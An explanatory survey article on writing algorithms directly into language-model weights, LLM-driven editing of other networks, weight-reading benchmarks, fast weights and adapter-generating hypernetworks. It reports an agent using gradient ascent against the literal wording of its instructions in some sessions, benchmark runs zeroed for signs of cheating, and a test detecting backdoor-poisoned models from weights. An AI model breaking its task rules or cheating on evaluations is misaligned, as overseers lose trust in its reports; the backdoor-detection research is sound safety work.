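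Part of the gap reflects how people train these networks. Long chains of carries are rare in random problems, so Zarechnev trained his networks on extra examples of them. His earlier set-up withdrew these examples whenever accuracy rose, and only about one in ten training runs from random weights produced a network that could add. When he raised the share of carry-heavy problems and phased them out on a fixed schedule, all three runs succeeded.

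Hand-written designs have shrunk too. Ganesan (2026) reports in *Infinity Machine* that an AI agent designed a 5-parameter adder that passed all 10,010 official checks. The previous record was 10 parameters under a strict reading of the rules and 6 under a disputed one.

These counts omit a lot of the algorithm. The rules count a number once even if the network uses it in several places, and they leave out fixed position codes, so much of the method is in the architecture the designer chose. Trained entries benefit from this too. The first two had 6,080 and 1,644 parameters, and much of the reduction since then came from better architectures. An exact adder is still tiny compared with a language model, so a shortage of parameters can't explain why language models add long numbers badly.

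### Adding a circuit to a language model

Tracr's networks contain only the compiled program and can't use language. In *Don't Train It, Write It*, Rivadeneira Quintero (2026) put algorithms into two pretrained models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Gemma-3-1B-it, by having an AI agent, Claude Code, write the weights. The agent added new attention heads and neurons to existing layers, whereas other agents have altered a model's existing weights. The original weights stayed the same in 54 of the 55 official sessions.

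Each group of new components sits behind a gate. If *h* is the residual stream and *L(h)* is what the original layer adds to it, the enlarged layer produces

*h′ = h + L(h) + g(h) M(h)*

*M(h)* is the output of the new components and *g(h)* is the gate, a single number computed from the residual stream. The agent builds the gate from functions that output exactly zero below a threshold, so when the prompt doesn't contain the gate's trigger, the new components add exactly zero and the layer works as before.

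An official session followed these rules:

- The agent could read the weights freely but could run the model only 50 times, on up to 512 prompts each time.
- It practised on short problems and could ask for its overall score on hidden validation problems, but it never saw those problems or the final test.
- It could not use backpropagation or fit weights to the answers of example problems.

A later audit found that the agent had used small numerical searches to choose some design constants in 21 of the 55 sessions. In 13 of those sessions it used a form of gradient ascent, which violated the literal wording of its instructions, but none of the searches used the answers to the tasks.

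The agent also had a manual based on earlier development sessions. For multiplication and two of the reasoning tasks, the manual described designs that had already worked, so those sessions test whether a fresh agent can turn a documented design into exact weights. For two other tasks, the manual stated only what the module should compute, and the agent had to design the circuit itself. The limit of 50 runs doesn't include the work done to produce the manual.

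### How one addition module works

One of the addition modules has 330 neurons and 90 attention heads spread over six layers. The prompt is always "What is *a* + *b*? Reply with only the final number.", and the module handles it in these steps:

1. A head checks whether the word "Reply" stands at a fixed distance from the start of the answer. If it doesn't, the gates stay at zero.
2. Other heads measure how many digits the numbers have.
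3. Heads in the next layer use this length to fetch the two digits that belong to the answer digit the model is about to write.
4. Two more layers work out whether a carry arrives from the right. A column produces a carry if its digits add up to 10 or more, and passes one on if they add up to exactly 9.
5. The last layer adds the two digits and the carry, keeps the final digit of the result and raises the score of the matching token.

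In 48 + 53, the units column produces a carry, which makes the tens column carry too. The model writes the answer from left to right, so it must compute both carries before it writes the first digit, which is the 1 carried into the hundreds column.

In all ten addition sessions, five of them on a smaller Qwen model, the edited model reached 100% accuracy on every length up to 30 digits, although the agent could run the model on at most 12 digits. The unedited 1.5-billion-weight model, reasoning step by step, solved 15% of 15-digit problems and no 20-digit problems. The modules extrapolate because the same procedure works for any column, as long as the attention heads still find the right digits.

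However, they are not exact for every input. Each module checks for carries across a limited number of columns, and a run of five to eight columns that each add up to 9 can make it fail. The sum 4,444,444,444 + 5,555,555,556 has nine such columns in a row. A random column adds up to 9 about one time in ten, so fewer than one run of five is expected in the 3,000 problems of a session's final test. AdderBoard's official check would be more likely to expose this weakness, because it includes the longest possible carry chains.

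### Multiplication and reasoning puzzles

Multiplication gave the clearest result. The agent practised with numbers of up to 6 digits, and its modules scored 100% in both models on lengths the unedited models could not handle, up to 20 digits. A LoRA trained on 25,600 practice examples, as many as the agent's whole prompt budget, scored 1.3% in Qwen and 2.1% in Gemma. Qwen had scored only 0.3% at these lengths with step-by-step reasoning, but 59% of all its answers hit the 2,048-token limit, so a longer limit might have helped somewhat.

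Other modules solved six of the 24 puzzle types in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tests. In three of these types, the model must work out who holds which object after a series of swaps. In the other three, it must work out who is lying, whether a walk ends where it began, or whether a logical expression is true. Rivadeneira Quintero combined the best modules in a single copy of each model. On a scale where guessing scores 0, Qwen's score rose from 19.95 to 41.05 and Gemma's from 10.25 to 32.86. The much larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores at most 35.01.

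Each puzzle type contributes at most 100/24, or about 4.2 points. The table shows Qwen's accuracy on the public questions and the most that each type could add to the overall score.

| Puzzle type | Guessing | One pass | Best with step-by-step reasoning | With module | Possible gain in overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps, 3 objects | 33.3% | 31.6% | 38.0% | 99.3% | 4.2 |
| Swaps, 5 objects | 20.0% | 17.6% | 16.8% | 99.6% | 4.2 |
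| Swaps, 7 objects | 14.3% | 13.6% | 18.4% | 99.7% | 4.2 |
| Liars | 50.0% | 52.8% | 83.6% | 100% | 3.9 |
| Walks | 50.0% | 57.2% | 80.8% | 100% | 3.6 |
| Logical expressions | 50.0% | 83.6% | 87.2% | 100% | 1.4 |

Nearly three fifths of the possible gain comes from the swap puzzles, which Qwen could not solve even with the algorithm explained in its prompt. The modules for those puzzles added a new ability. The other three mostly made an existing ability reliable and let Qwen use it without writing out its reasoning.

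Both combined models behaved like the original models in the other tests. They had the same scores on the other 18 puzzle types and gave the same answers to all 15,845 questions from five other benchmarks. Their next-token probabilities also matched those of the original models, run at the same numerical precision, at all 1,023,000 positions in a sample of Wikipedia text. The 1.5-billion-weight model overtook its larger relative only because it became nearly perfect on a quarter of the test.

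### Failures and sensitivity to wording

Five of the 50 multiplication and puzzle sessions reached the 12-hour limit without producing a module, and four of the 45 finished modules had measurable side effects. In Gemma, no multiplication module worked alongside the swap modules. The modules are also sensitive to hardware. On a laptop, three of the five Qwen multiplication modules gave the same wrong answer to a sample problem as the original model.

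Changes in wording reduce accuracy more. An early swap module was 100% accurate on its own practice problems but only 25% to 31% accurate when the sentences had a different structure. Rivadeneira Quintero then added a warning about this to the manual and ran a second round, in which most modules kept their accuracy on reworded problems. The combined Gemma model still dropped to 78.3% on reworded walks and to 57.7% on walks described by left and right turns.

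The modules handled rewording better than the LoRAs. On reworded liar puzzles in Qwen, the modules scored 100%, while the LoRA fell to 55.8% from 99.9% with the original wording. The comparison is less even for the swap puzzles, because the agents in those sessions had a manual with a warning that the sentence structure would change, while the LoRA had only the practice examples. Rivadeneira Quintero also acknowledges that a plain LoRA is not the best trained method for handling longer numbers. The comparison therefore shows what ordinary fine-tuning can do with the same number of examples, not how well the best training methods would do.

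*Don't Train It, Write It* is a single-author preprint, and its code and test sets are due for release only after peer review. Rivadeneira Quintero fixed the tests and success criteria in advance and timestamped them publicly, which makes it harder to choose favourable results afterwards. AI agents wrote much of the code and audited the method, so an independent replication would be valuable.

### Compiling by formula, and compiling a whole processor

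An agent that redesigns each circuit takes hours. Sah (2026), in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, instead describes a compiler that computes the weights for addition, subtraction and multiplication from formulas. A major obstacle is normalisation, a step in which modern language models rescale the residual stream by a factor that varies from token to token. In Sah's models it can vary more than 250-fold, which would ruin any circuit with fixed thresholds. The compiler therefore carries a reference value *r* next to each value *x*. Normalisation multiplies both by the same factor *λ*, and the circuit approximates their ratio, in which the factor cancels:

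*λx / λr = x / r*

Sah reports that compiled versions of IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Qwen3.5-4B reached 99.2% and 100% accuracy on 6-digit arithmetic, compared with 42.2% and 61.7% for LoRAs trained on 12,800 examples. The compiled models could also do a calculation in the middle of a sentence and then carry on writing, which the LoRAs never did. However, the circuit needs its own space in the residual stream, which in Qwen3.5-4B adds 2,555 dimensions to the original 2,560. Sah's paper is also a single-author preprint.

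A more general approach is to write a processor into the weights once and then give it programs to run. Qwenputer, a project by Divyansh Agrawal, adds layers to Qwen3.5-4B that work as a 32-bit processor, and his QwenPU extends it. In principle this gives the model every algorithm that fits in the processor's memory, but the programs run very slowly. When QwenPU executes a small story-writing network as a program, it takes about 25,000 tokens of internal work to produce one character.

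Chawla and Dhiman avoided this delay by compiling a story generator directly into 40 extra layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B, so generating each character takes one token. They had to train the generator under tight limits on its arithmetic, and it predicts text less well than the network QwenPU runs (1.145 bits per character versus 0.894; lower is better). The combined model takes 18.1 gigabytes, while 0.8 billion 16-bit weights need about 1.6 gigabytes. Its stories also become inconsistent about their characters within a few sentences.

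### Would a calculator do the same job?

A language model that can call a calculator doesn't need multiplication in its weights. The puzzles can also be solved outside the network. Rivadeneira Quintero cites Turnstyle, a system that reaches 100% on the swap and liar puzzles with an external parser and solver. He had planned to compare his modules with an external solver but did not do so for the puzzles or multiplication.

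The usual defense of a compiled circuit is that it needs no outside help. Sah points out that a tool call interrupts the model's writing and depends on another program. Chawla and Dhiman argue that a built-in component comes with the model and works without a remote service. But they concede that a small separate model can also run locally, may need fewer resources and is easier to update, and they claim no practical advantage over it. Their system still uses an outside program to decide when to call the story generator. In Sah's comparison, a tool router leaves the model's language ability unchanged and adds no overhead to the network.

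A circuit inside the network could have an advantage over a tool because later layers could use its result within the same pass, as part of a longer chain of reasoning. The modules that Rivadeneira Quintero describes don't do this yet, because they respond only to particular forms of question. He also estimated how much exact arithmetic would help with word problems. On GSM-HARD, a set of word problems with large numbers, a perfect calculator for addition and subtraction raised Qwen's score from 23.5% to 28.25%, and one for all four operations raised it to 32%. Even with perfect arithmetic, the model would still get most of the problems wrong for other reasons.

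Such an edit therefore gives a new ability to a model working alone but adds little to a system that already has a calculator.

### Which abilities have an algorithm to write down?

Every task in these experiments except story writing already had a program that solves it exactly, and Rivadeneira Quintero used such programs to check the answer keys. Sorting, searching and checking logical formulas also have known algorithms, so they are natural candidates for future modules.

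Some algorithms don't fit into a single pass, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Euclid's method for the greatest common divisor can need nearly 100 successive divisions for two 20-digit numbers. A module could write intermediate results into the text and read them back, or a compiled processor could run the loop. Either way, the model would need many tokens to produce one answer.

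Nobody has a hand-written program for most of what people want from a language model, such as translating a novel or judging whether an argument is convincing, so the only thing to compile is a trained network. Chawla and Dhiman had no algorithm for writing stories, so they trained a network and compiled that. Even in arithmetic word problems, the hard part is often working out from ordinary language which calculation to do. Attempts to write such understanding by hand have tended to work less well than learning from large amounts of data, a pattern the computer scientist Richard Sutton called the bitter lesson.

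## Can a language model read and edit another network's weights?

Skills without a known algorithm still have to come from training, but an editor could improve on what training produced if it could work out what the weights do. In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT published *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, a blog post describing how they gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of other networks and asked it to interpret, write or repair them without gradient training. In weight-space programming, the language model decides what to inspect and what to write (*Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming*, 2026), whereas ROME and MEMIT compute every edit by a fixed formula.

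Other researchers have reproduced several of the results. Astra can write small game-playing networks and recognise what some other networks do. Its best-known edit, to the language model Qwen3.5-0.8B, seems to have removed a fault that kept the model from using skill it already had.

### What Astra could see and run

Astra had much more help in some experiments than in others.

| Task | What Astra had | Could it run the network? | Result |
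|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the game a small network plays | The weights as text, with the input channels labelled | No | Recognised networks for Pong, Pac-Man, Breakout and Freeway |
| Write a network that plays Breakout | The game's rules and source code | No; it had one reply and no tools | Score of 517 |
| Write a Go network with about 1.5 million weights | A description of the task | At most 50 times | A network that plays Go |
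| Repair Qwen3.5-0.8B | The weights, Python and practice questions | Yes | 7.9% → 48.1% on MATH-500 |

In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated the first two experiments during a three-day project at the Alan Turing Institute. They also report criticisms from others, including Matthew Honnibal, a software developer, who objected that Takehi and colleagues use "natively reading weights" for very different set-ups. By his count, only three experiments relied on the raw weights alone. Astra could use Python in every experiment on a language model, and in the Qwen experiment it could also run the model.

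Astra's success can depend on what it is allowed to inspect. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* mentions a test in which Astra had to tell which of two language models was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users or agreed with them too readily. Astra couldn't tell from the weights, but it could once it was able to inspect the models' attention patterns.

Astra also repaired a failing control network by changing 3.5% of its weights. Goworek and colleagues did not repeat that repair, and they note that Takehi and colleagues ran most conditions only once. There is therefore little evidence about how reliably Astra can make such repairs.

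### Reading small networks

In the replication, Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each looked at the four game-playing networks three times and named the game correctly every time. They also tried to identify the shapes that three small image generators draw, and Astra was right in 9 of 9 cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 8 of 9. When Goworek and colleagues shuffled the weights within each matrix, both models did no better than chance, so their answers depended on the weights.

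Smaller models can do some of this too. Willison (2026) ran Qwen3.8-27B on his laptop and got it to interpret one of the example networks. In a larger test by Goworek and colleagues, the same model named the right game in 50 of 132 runs, compared with 17 of 116 when they shuffled the weights.

But much of the information is easy to see without a language model. Each game takes place on a 10-by-10 grid, and every weight in the first layer corresponds to a known square and a known kind of object, such as an obstacle. The software engineer Sean Goedecke used a few lines of code to plot how large the weights were for each square. Such plots show Breakout's paddle as a row along the bottom and Pac-Man's maze as a pattern of corridors. These patterns appear because the weights for squares that an object never occupied during training received no gradient and stayed small. Goedecke concluded that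 language models are not superhuman at reading weights.

To find out whether Astra reads anything beyond this layout, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games outside the original experiment:

- **Whac-A-Mole.** Astra found the nine holes and named the game in all three runs. It thought the player collects a mole by stepping on it, but the player actually has to stand still to hit it.
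- **An asteroid falling toward a spaceship.** Astra described the movement almost perfectly but never noticed that the ship fires the hazards. It called the game Frogger every time.
- **A shooter fixed to the middle row.** In one run of three, Astra reasoned that "up" and "down" must fire shots, because their weights were strong although the player never leaves the row.

The third case is some evidence that Astra reasoned about what the network does. In most runs, though, Astra recovered where things were but not how the game worked.

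*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* removes the labels that help in the games. It tests Claude Opus 5.5 on image classifiers with about 125,000 weights. Opus received the weights as plain text and had no tools. It did some local arithmetic accurately, such as calculating that one network had stopped training after about three steps.

Its descriptions of the images were much less reliable. It correctly named CIFAR-10, a collection of pictures of vehicles and animals, but gave the same answer for networks trained on pictures of fast food. It also mistook a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy for one that recognised animals.

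Renumbering the outputs of a CIFAR-10 network showed that Opus read the grouping of the classes from the weights but supplied their names from memory. The vehicles normally have numbers 0, 1, 8 and 9, and the test moved them to 2, 4, 5 and 7. Opus still grouped those four outputs together, but it named them by the standard order, calling output 2 "bird" when it now stood for "airplane". Most of these tests used a single run of one model, and none tested Astra.

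Safety researchers would like to find hidden faults in a model by reading its weights, without running it. Goworek and colleagues trained small language models to write gibberish whenever a secret keyword appeared, then gave Astra the weights of a clean model and a poisoned one as text. Astra identified the poisoned model in 10 of 10 runs when it had been poisoned throughout training, and in 7 of 10 when it had been poisoned only at the end. Guessing would get at least 7 right about 17% of the time. In a harder test with two adapters, one trained to lie or run scams, Astra found the malicious one in 23 of 32 cases, which guessing would match or beat about 1% of the time. But it never found the keyword or described what a malicious model did.

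### Writing a network from scratch

Astra's three new Breakout networks scored 514, 550 and 307, compared with the original 517. A network that Takehi and colleagues trained with a standard RL method scored only 25, but that is probably a weak baseline. Goworek and colleagues cite another study in which a tuned version of the method scored 679, although the scoring may have differed.

They also asked Astra for networks to play mirrored and upside-down versions of Breakout, which exist nowhere else. These networks scored 515 on average. Astra's network for the ordinary game scored 0.5 on the mirrored version and 0.0 on the upside-down one, so Astra had not simply recalled a finished network.

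The original Breakout network has 20,486 weights, of which only 815 are non-zero, and it uses 6 of the 32 units in its first layer. Two of those units track which way the ball is moving, and the other four predict the column where it will land after bouncing off the walls. The second layer moves the paddle toward that column. Its weights have values in the hundreds, so its units behave almost like on/off switches. Nothing in the network responds to the bricks.

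To confirm this, Goworek and colleagues had Astra and Opus 5.5 separately translate the network back into Python without running it. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

The writing model therefore needs a strategy it can state as rules, as did the AI agent that built gated arithmetic modules inside language models. Goworek and colleagues tested a task without such rules by asking Astra for a network that recognises handwritten digits, without giving it any images. Its three attempts averaged 49.6% accuracy, well above the 10% expected from guessing, so Astra had turned a rough idea of what digits look like into working weights. But a very simple use of real data, comparing each image with the average image of each digit, gives 82.0%, and a trained network of the same size reaches 96.7%.

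The ability to write weights is recent and has improved quickly. Two models from July 2026, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote strong game-playing programs in Python but only weak networks. Astra's networks score half to two thirds as much as its Python programs. Opus 5.5 can also write working networks, though in five of nine runs it reached its output limit before writing any weights.

### The edit that raised a mathematics score

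Qwen3.5-0.8B writes out its reasoning before it answers, and it often got stuck repeating the same passage. According to *Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей* (2026), a Russian news report, Astra analysed the model's work on practice questions and found a direction in the weights of layers 15 and 19 linked to the repetition. It then corrected that direction by changing 131,072 weights.

| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Before the edit | After the edit |
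|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 answers that reached the 32,768-token limit | 93% | 33.1% |
| Score on MATH-500 | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| Score on GSM8K | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| Score on IFEval (following instructions) | 21% | 62.3% |

Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, describe this kind of repair as projecting out the directions that cause repetition. If *d* is a vector of length 1 in the unwanted direction, a simple version is

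*W′ = W − λ d dᵀ W*

This removes a fraction *λ* of the matrix's output along *d* and leaves the rest unchanged. With *d* = (1, 0) and *λ* = 1, an output of (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). Astra's edit may not have had exactly this form, but weakening one direction in this way doesn't teach a model any mathematics.

A small change can still matter a lot when a model is caught in a loop. Suppose the model repeats a 200-token passage and has a 0.1% chance of leaving the loop after each repetition. The token limit allows about 160 repetitions, so the model has an 85% chance of never leaving the loop. If an edit raises the chance of leaving after each repetition to 1%, the chance of never leaving falls to 20%.

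The scores fit this explanation. After the edit, the model finished its answer on an additional 60% or so of the MATH-500 questions, and its score rose by 40 percentage points. So roughly two thirds of the answers it could now finish were correct, which suggests it already had most of the skill it needed. Its score at following instructions probably improved for the same reason, because a model that never finishes its answer can't deliver what the user asked for.

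Takehi and colleagues also tried the method on Gemma 3 270M, which rarely looped. Astra could not significantly improve Gemma's mathematics, because the model's ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra had no single local cause. This supports the view that the Qwen edit removed an obstacle. But Gemma has a third as many weights as Qwen, so it may also have had less hidden skill to recover.

If looping was the main problem, a different way of choosing tokens should help the unedited model too. Takehi and colleagues used the same generation settings before and after the edit, which is a fair way to compare two sets of weights but doesn't show the best the original weights can do. Goworek and colleagues cite an analysis by Curtis Pyke, who found that the gain shrinks sharply under other sampling settings, but they give no figures. This is further evidence of latent ability, though only a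 pass@k test of the unedited model under its best settings would show how much of the gain was latent.

The repair is still useful because users get finished answers without having to find better settings. *Self-WSP* notes that Astra never saw the test questions and could check its edits only on practice questions from the training data. Memorised test answers therefore can't explain the higher score.

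### Writing worked examples into the weights

Language models have also edited weights to replace worked examples in a prompt. Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, gave four frontier models examples of six tasks and asked them to edit weaker models to do the tasks without the examples. In most runs, the editor measured how the examples shifted the residual stream at the end of the prompt, then wrote that shift into the weights, a technique nobody had told it about.

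The edited models were as accurate as the same models given examples in the prompt or fine-tuned on those examples. They usually predicted ordinary text as well as before, but did worse when the task was reworded. Some edits used MLP units that responded to the exact format of the prompt, which would explain the drop. One editor was also less accurate than fine-tuning once Skianis and Likas counted its unfinished runs. When the editors could not write examples beyond those given, only the strongest one matched the other methods.

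The unedited models could already do these tasks with examples in the prompt, so the edits made a latent ability permanent.

### A wider test of repairs

Marasini and colleagues built a benchmark of 42 tasks, on networks ranging from 2,000 weights to 7 billion. Agents work in a closed environment that records every use of the network and blocks gradient training. For repairs, the score combines the gain with its costs:

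*S = G × e^(−2.23D) × (1 − 0.1u) × (1 − 0.1c)*

- *G* is the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieves.
- *D* is the drop in performance on unrelated tests, such as general knowledge.
- *u* measures the size of the edit relative to the model.
- *c* is the share of the allowed test runs that the agent used.

If an edit achieves 60% of the possible improvement but lowers unrelated performance by 0.1, it can score at most 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

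| Type of task | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek v4-flash | GPT-6.1-sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read weights (10 tasks) | 0.671 | 0.656 | 0.744 | 0.470 | 0.928 |
| Repair a network (13) | 0.300 | 0.381 | 0.404 | 0.187 | 0.571 |
| Recognise impossible edits (5) | 0.491 | 0.500 | 0.492 | 0.181 | 0.260 |
| Write a network (6) | 0.369 | 0.569 | 0.829 | 0.000 | 0.863 |
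| Compress without data (8) | 0.177 | 0.225 | 0.207 | 0.238 | 0.220 |

As in the replication, the strongest models did well at reading and writing small networks. Repairing language models was much harder. Marasini and colleagues report that agents largely failed to fix the intended behaviour without damaging the model's general abilities, and that no agent came close to a repair fitted with gradients. Each score combines gain and damage, so the table doesn't show how much each contributed to the low results.

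Four of the repair tasks involve models that, like Qwen, get stuck in reasoning loops. Opus scored above zero on three of them and Sonnet on one, while Haiku and DeepSeek scored zero on all four. The published averages imply that Opus averaged only about 0.28 across the four. GPT-6.1-sol did not attempt these tasks, which makes its repair score look better than it should beside the others. Opus averaged about 0.46 on the nine repair tasks that GPT-6.1-sol did attempt. Astra was not tested, so these results don't contradict its success with Qwen, but they suggest that such repairs are difficult even for other strong models.

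Agents also struggled to tell a blocked skill from a missing one. The three Claude models scored close to 0.5, about what guessing would give. Marasini and colleagues assume that an edit is impossible if it needs knowledge the model never had. These tasks therefore test whether an agent can recognise such cases, not whether the assumption is true.

Two things may have lowered the scores. An automatic audit gave zero to any run with signs of cheating, including 11 of Opus's 77 runs, and nobody has yet checked whether those runs broke the rules. For half of the tasks, the known solution also used methods unavailable to the agents, such as fitting the edit to sample prompts with gradients. Some of those tasks may be impossible to solve from the weights alone.

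### Did the edits come from understanding or from trial and error?

Astra could not have found its Breakout networks by trial and error, because it wrote each one in a single reply without running anything. It must have understood the game and how to turn a strategy into weights. But writing a network from scratch doesn't require understanding a trained one.

The Qwen edit involved both understanding and testing. The successful session took about 20.3 hours, according to the Russian business magazine Инк, and Astra tested its ideas on mathematics problems as it worked. It also identified a specific cause, and the number of unfinished answers fell as expected from that diagnosis. But a higher score alone doesn't prove the diagnosis was right, since Gan and Isola's random changes raised scores too. A useful comparison would be to give a simple search program the same number of practice tests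 and see whether it finds an equally good edit. Root.cz's *AI už dokáže upravovat neuronové sítě bez jejich přetrénování* reports that Takehi and colleagues published their complete logs, so others can check how many edits Astra tried and rejected.

Astra seems to work much as a human researcher would. When it analysed small language models, it multiplied weight matrices to find the attention heads that copy earlier text. This method comes from Elhage and colleagues, and nobody had mentioned it to Astra. In Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, the Oxford researcher Fazl Barez says that Astra probably has these abilities only because its training included earlier experiments by people. But applying a known method to an unfamiliar network still requires some understanding of both.

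Whether an editor understands the weights or relies on search affects how far such editing can go. Search needs a test that shows whether each change helped, which takes a lot of computation when every test means running a large model on many questions. An editor that understood the weights could work with fewer tests and might improve skills that are hard to score. Even for small networks, Goworek and colleagues suspect that running a frontier model as the editor could cost more than training the network from scratch. The networks Astra edited are also thousands of times smaller than Astra, so its success with them doesn't show that it could find a similar fault in a model of its own size.

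## Can networks learn to change or generate their own weights?

Besides asking language models to edit other networks, researchers have built networks that rewrite their own weights as they run, networks that generate weights for another model, and language models that choose their own fine-tuning. In all three cases, the system first learned through ordinary training how to make useful changes. In the language-model experiments that repeated the process for several rounds, most of the gain came in the first one or two, and some models then got worse.

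### Fast weights and the delta rule

In the early 1990s, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed splitting a network into a slow network and a fast one. Gradient descent trains the slow network, which rewrites the fast network's weights at every step of the input. This lets the fast network store recent input and retrieve it later.

In one version, the slow network produces a key *k* and a value *v* at each step and adds their product to the fast weights:

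*W ← W + vkᵀ*

This rule can only add. If the network writes a new value under an old key, the matrix afterwards returns the sum of the two values. In 2021, Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber showed that linear attention, a cheaper version of a transformer's attention, works in essentially this way. They replaced the addition with the delta rule, a learning rule from 1960:

*W ← W + β(v − Wk)kᵀ*

The rule first computes what the matrix already returns for the key, then corrects a fraction *β* of the error. For example, let *W* have rows (4, 0) and (0, 2), and let *k* = (1, 0), *v* = (2, 6) and *β* = 0.5.

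1. The matrix currently returns *Wk* = (4, 0), so the error is (−2, 6).
2. Half the error is (−1, 3). Multiplying it by *kᵀ* gives a change with rows (−1, 0) and (3, 0).
3. The new matrix has rows (3, 0) and (3, 2). It returns (3, 3) for this key, halfway between the old value and the new one.

The key (0, 1) still returns (0, 2). Setting *β* to 1 would have stored (2, 6) exactly, while plain addition would have given (6, 6).

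ROME's formula for fact edits reduces to this step when *C* is the identity matrix, the key has length 1 and *β* is 1. Unlike a ROME edit, which a researcher chooses and keeps, a fast-weight update uses keys, values and a *β* that the network itself computes for every token, and it usually lasts only until the text ends.

The delta rule is also one step of gradient descent on the squared error ½|*v* − *Wk*|², with learning rate *β*. The gradient with respect to *W* is −(*v* − *Wk*)*kᵀ*. The network is therefore training a small memory, *W*, as it processes its input.

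### A matrix that rewrites itself

The slow weights in this design stay fixed after training, so the network can't change how it learns. Schmidhuber also proposed a network that could change all its weights, including those that decide on the changes. In 2022, Irie and colleagues built a practical version, the self-referential weight matrix. Leaving out some functions that keep the numbers in range, a single matrix turns the input *x* into an output *y*, a key *k*, a query *q* and a learning rate *β*, then applies the delta rule to itself:

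*(y, k, q, β) = Wx*

*W ← W + β(Wq − Wk)kᵀ*

The update moves the matrix's output for the key toward its output for the query. It can change any part of *W*, including the rows that will produce the next key and learning rate. In principle, the network could learn to improve how it learns, and then improve how it makes those improvements.

Ordinary gradient descent still sets the matrix's starting values. Irie and colleagues tested the matrix on recognising new kinds of image from a few examples and on several computer games. It was competitive with other methods, but these results are far from showing that a network can keep improving its own learning rule.

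### Layers that train while the model runs

Recent architectures use larger memories. In the test-time training layers that Yu Sun and colleagues introduced in 2024, the memory can be a small network, and each update is a gradient step on a task such as reconstructing a token from a partial view of it. Google introduced Titans around the end of that year. Titans changes its memory more when a token produces a large gradient, which its designers treat as a sign of surprise, and it gradually erases old content to make room.

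Google's nested learning, from 2025, treats a model as a set of learning problems that run at different speeds, so some weights change much more often than others. Google's demonstration model, Hope, includes a version of Titans that modifies itself. Google reported that Hope models of up to about a billion weights scored better on language modelling than standard transformers of similar size.

Pretraining teaches these models what to store and how strongly to update their weights. The weight changes they make while running add information about the current text. In Yu Sun and colleagues' tests, that benefit kept growing as the text got longer, whereas Mamba, an architecture with a fixed-size memory, stopped improving after about 16,000 tokens. But the model normally returns to its trained weights before the next text, so it doesn't get better at learning from one text to the next.

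### Networks that write adapters

A hypernetwork does its work in a single pass. Given a condition *c*, such as a description of a task, the hypernetwork *h* outputs the two thin matrices of a LoRA for another model:

*(A, B) = h(c)*

Researchers train *h* by running the main model with the generated adapter, measuring the error in its answers and using gradients to adjust only *h*. Text-to-LoRA (2025) learned to reproduce existing task adapters from written descriptions of the tasks.

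*Program-as-Weights* (Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues, 2026) uses the method to make small text-processing tools. A user describes a function, such as marking urgent emails. One language model with 4 billion weights rewrites the description and adds examples. A second one, which Zhang and colleagues trained, produces an adapter for Qwen3-0.6B. Compiling the description into an adapter takes 2.33 seconds, and Qwen3-0.6B can then run the function on a laptop.

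The second model doesn't invent each adapter weight separately. For each type of matrix, training produces 64 building blocks *A₁* to *A₆₄*, and the model chooses how to mix them:

*A = α₁A₁ + … + α₆₄A₆₄*

It builds *B* in the same way. With seven adapted matrices in each of 28 layers, about 25,000 chosen numbers (28 × 7 × 64 × 2) determine some 38.5 million adapter weights. More flexible designs did worse.

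Zhang and colleagues tested the system on FuzzyBench, their own collection of such functions. None of the function descriptions in the test appeared in training.

| Model | Exact answers |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, prompt only | 9.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, best ordinary LoRA | 52.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, full fine-tuning | 58.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, generated adapters | 73.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, prompt only | 68.7% |

The fine-tuned models had the same data and training budget as the hypernetwork, but each appears to be one model trained on all the functions together, whereas the hypernetwork makes a separate adapter for each function. So the comparison doesn't show that a generated adapter beats a LoRA trained for a single function. The generated adapters also come with a cleaned-up task description from a larger model.

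GPT-5.2 wrote both the training and the test functions, so the test may be easier than real use. On 1,618 descriptions from users, the small model with generated adapters scored 50.7%, compared with 51.9% for Qwen3-32B.

### Turning documents into weights

Other hypernetworks read a document and produce an adapter that lets a model answer questions about it without having it in the prompt. Context distillation does this more slowly, by training a model without the document to imitate the same model with the document in its prompt. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) trains a hypernetwork to do the equivalent in one pass, and reports better results than context distillation when computing is limited. The hypernetwork processes long documents in chunks and gives longer documents higher-rank adapters. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) generates the adapter weights for all layers jointly, whereas *Doc-to-LoRA*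 handles each layer independently.

In *Internalizer*, Devine, Ryan and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to DeepSeek v4 Flash, a model with 284 billion weights. They trained most of the hypernetwork on small models, which takes less compute, and then added thin input and output layers to fit the large one. On unseen documents of up to 4,096 tokens, the model's top prediction for the next token was right 84.9% of the time with the adapter and 63.4% without it.

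This test supplies the correct earlier tokens before each prediction, so it measures how well the adapter stores the wording. A model could do well on it and still do poorly at answering questions or drawing conclusions. The 63.4% baseline comes from a model that had not been given the document, so the result doesn't show that an adapter works as well as having the document in the prompt.

Devine and colleagues do cite another 2026 system, LatentSkill, which turned files of instructions for AI agents into adapters that outperformed the same files in the prompt. In the fact-editing results, by contrast, a fact was more useful in the prompt than in the weights. One possible reason is that LatentSkill's hypernetwork learned from many examples how to make instructions usable, while ROME's formula only stores an answer.

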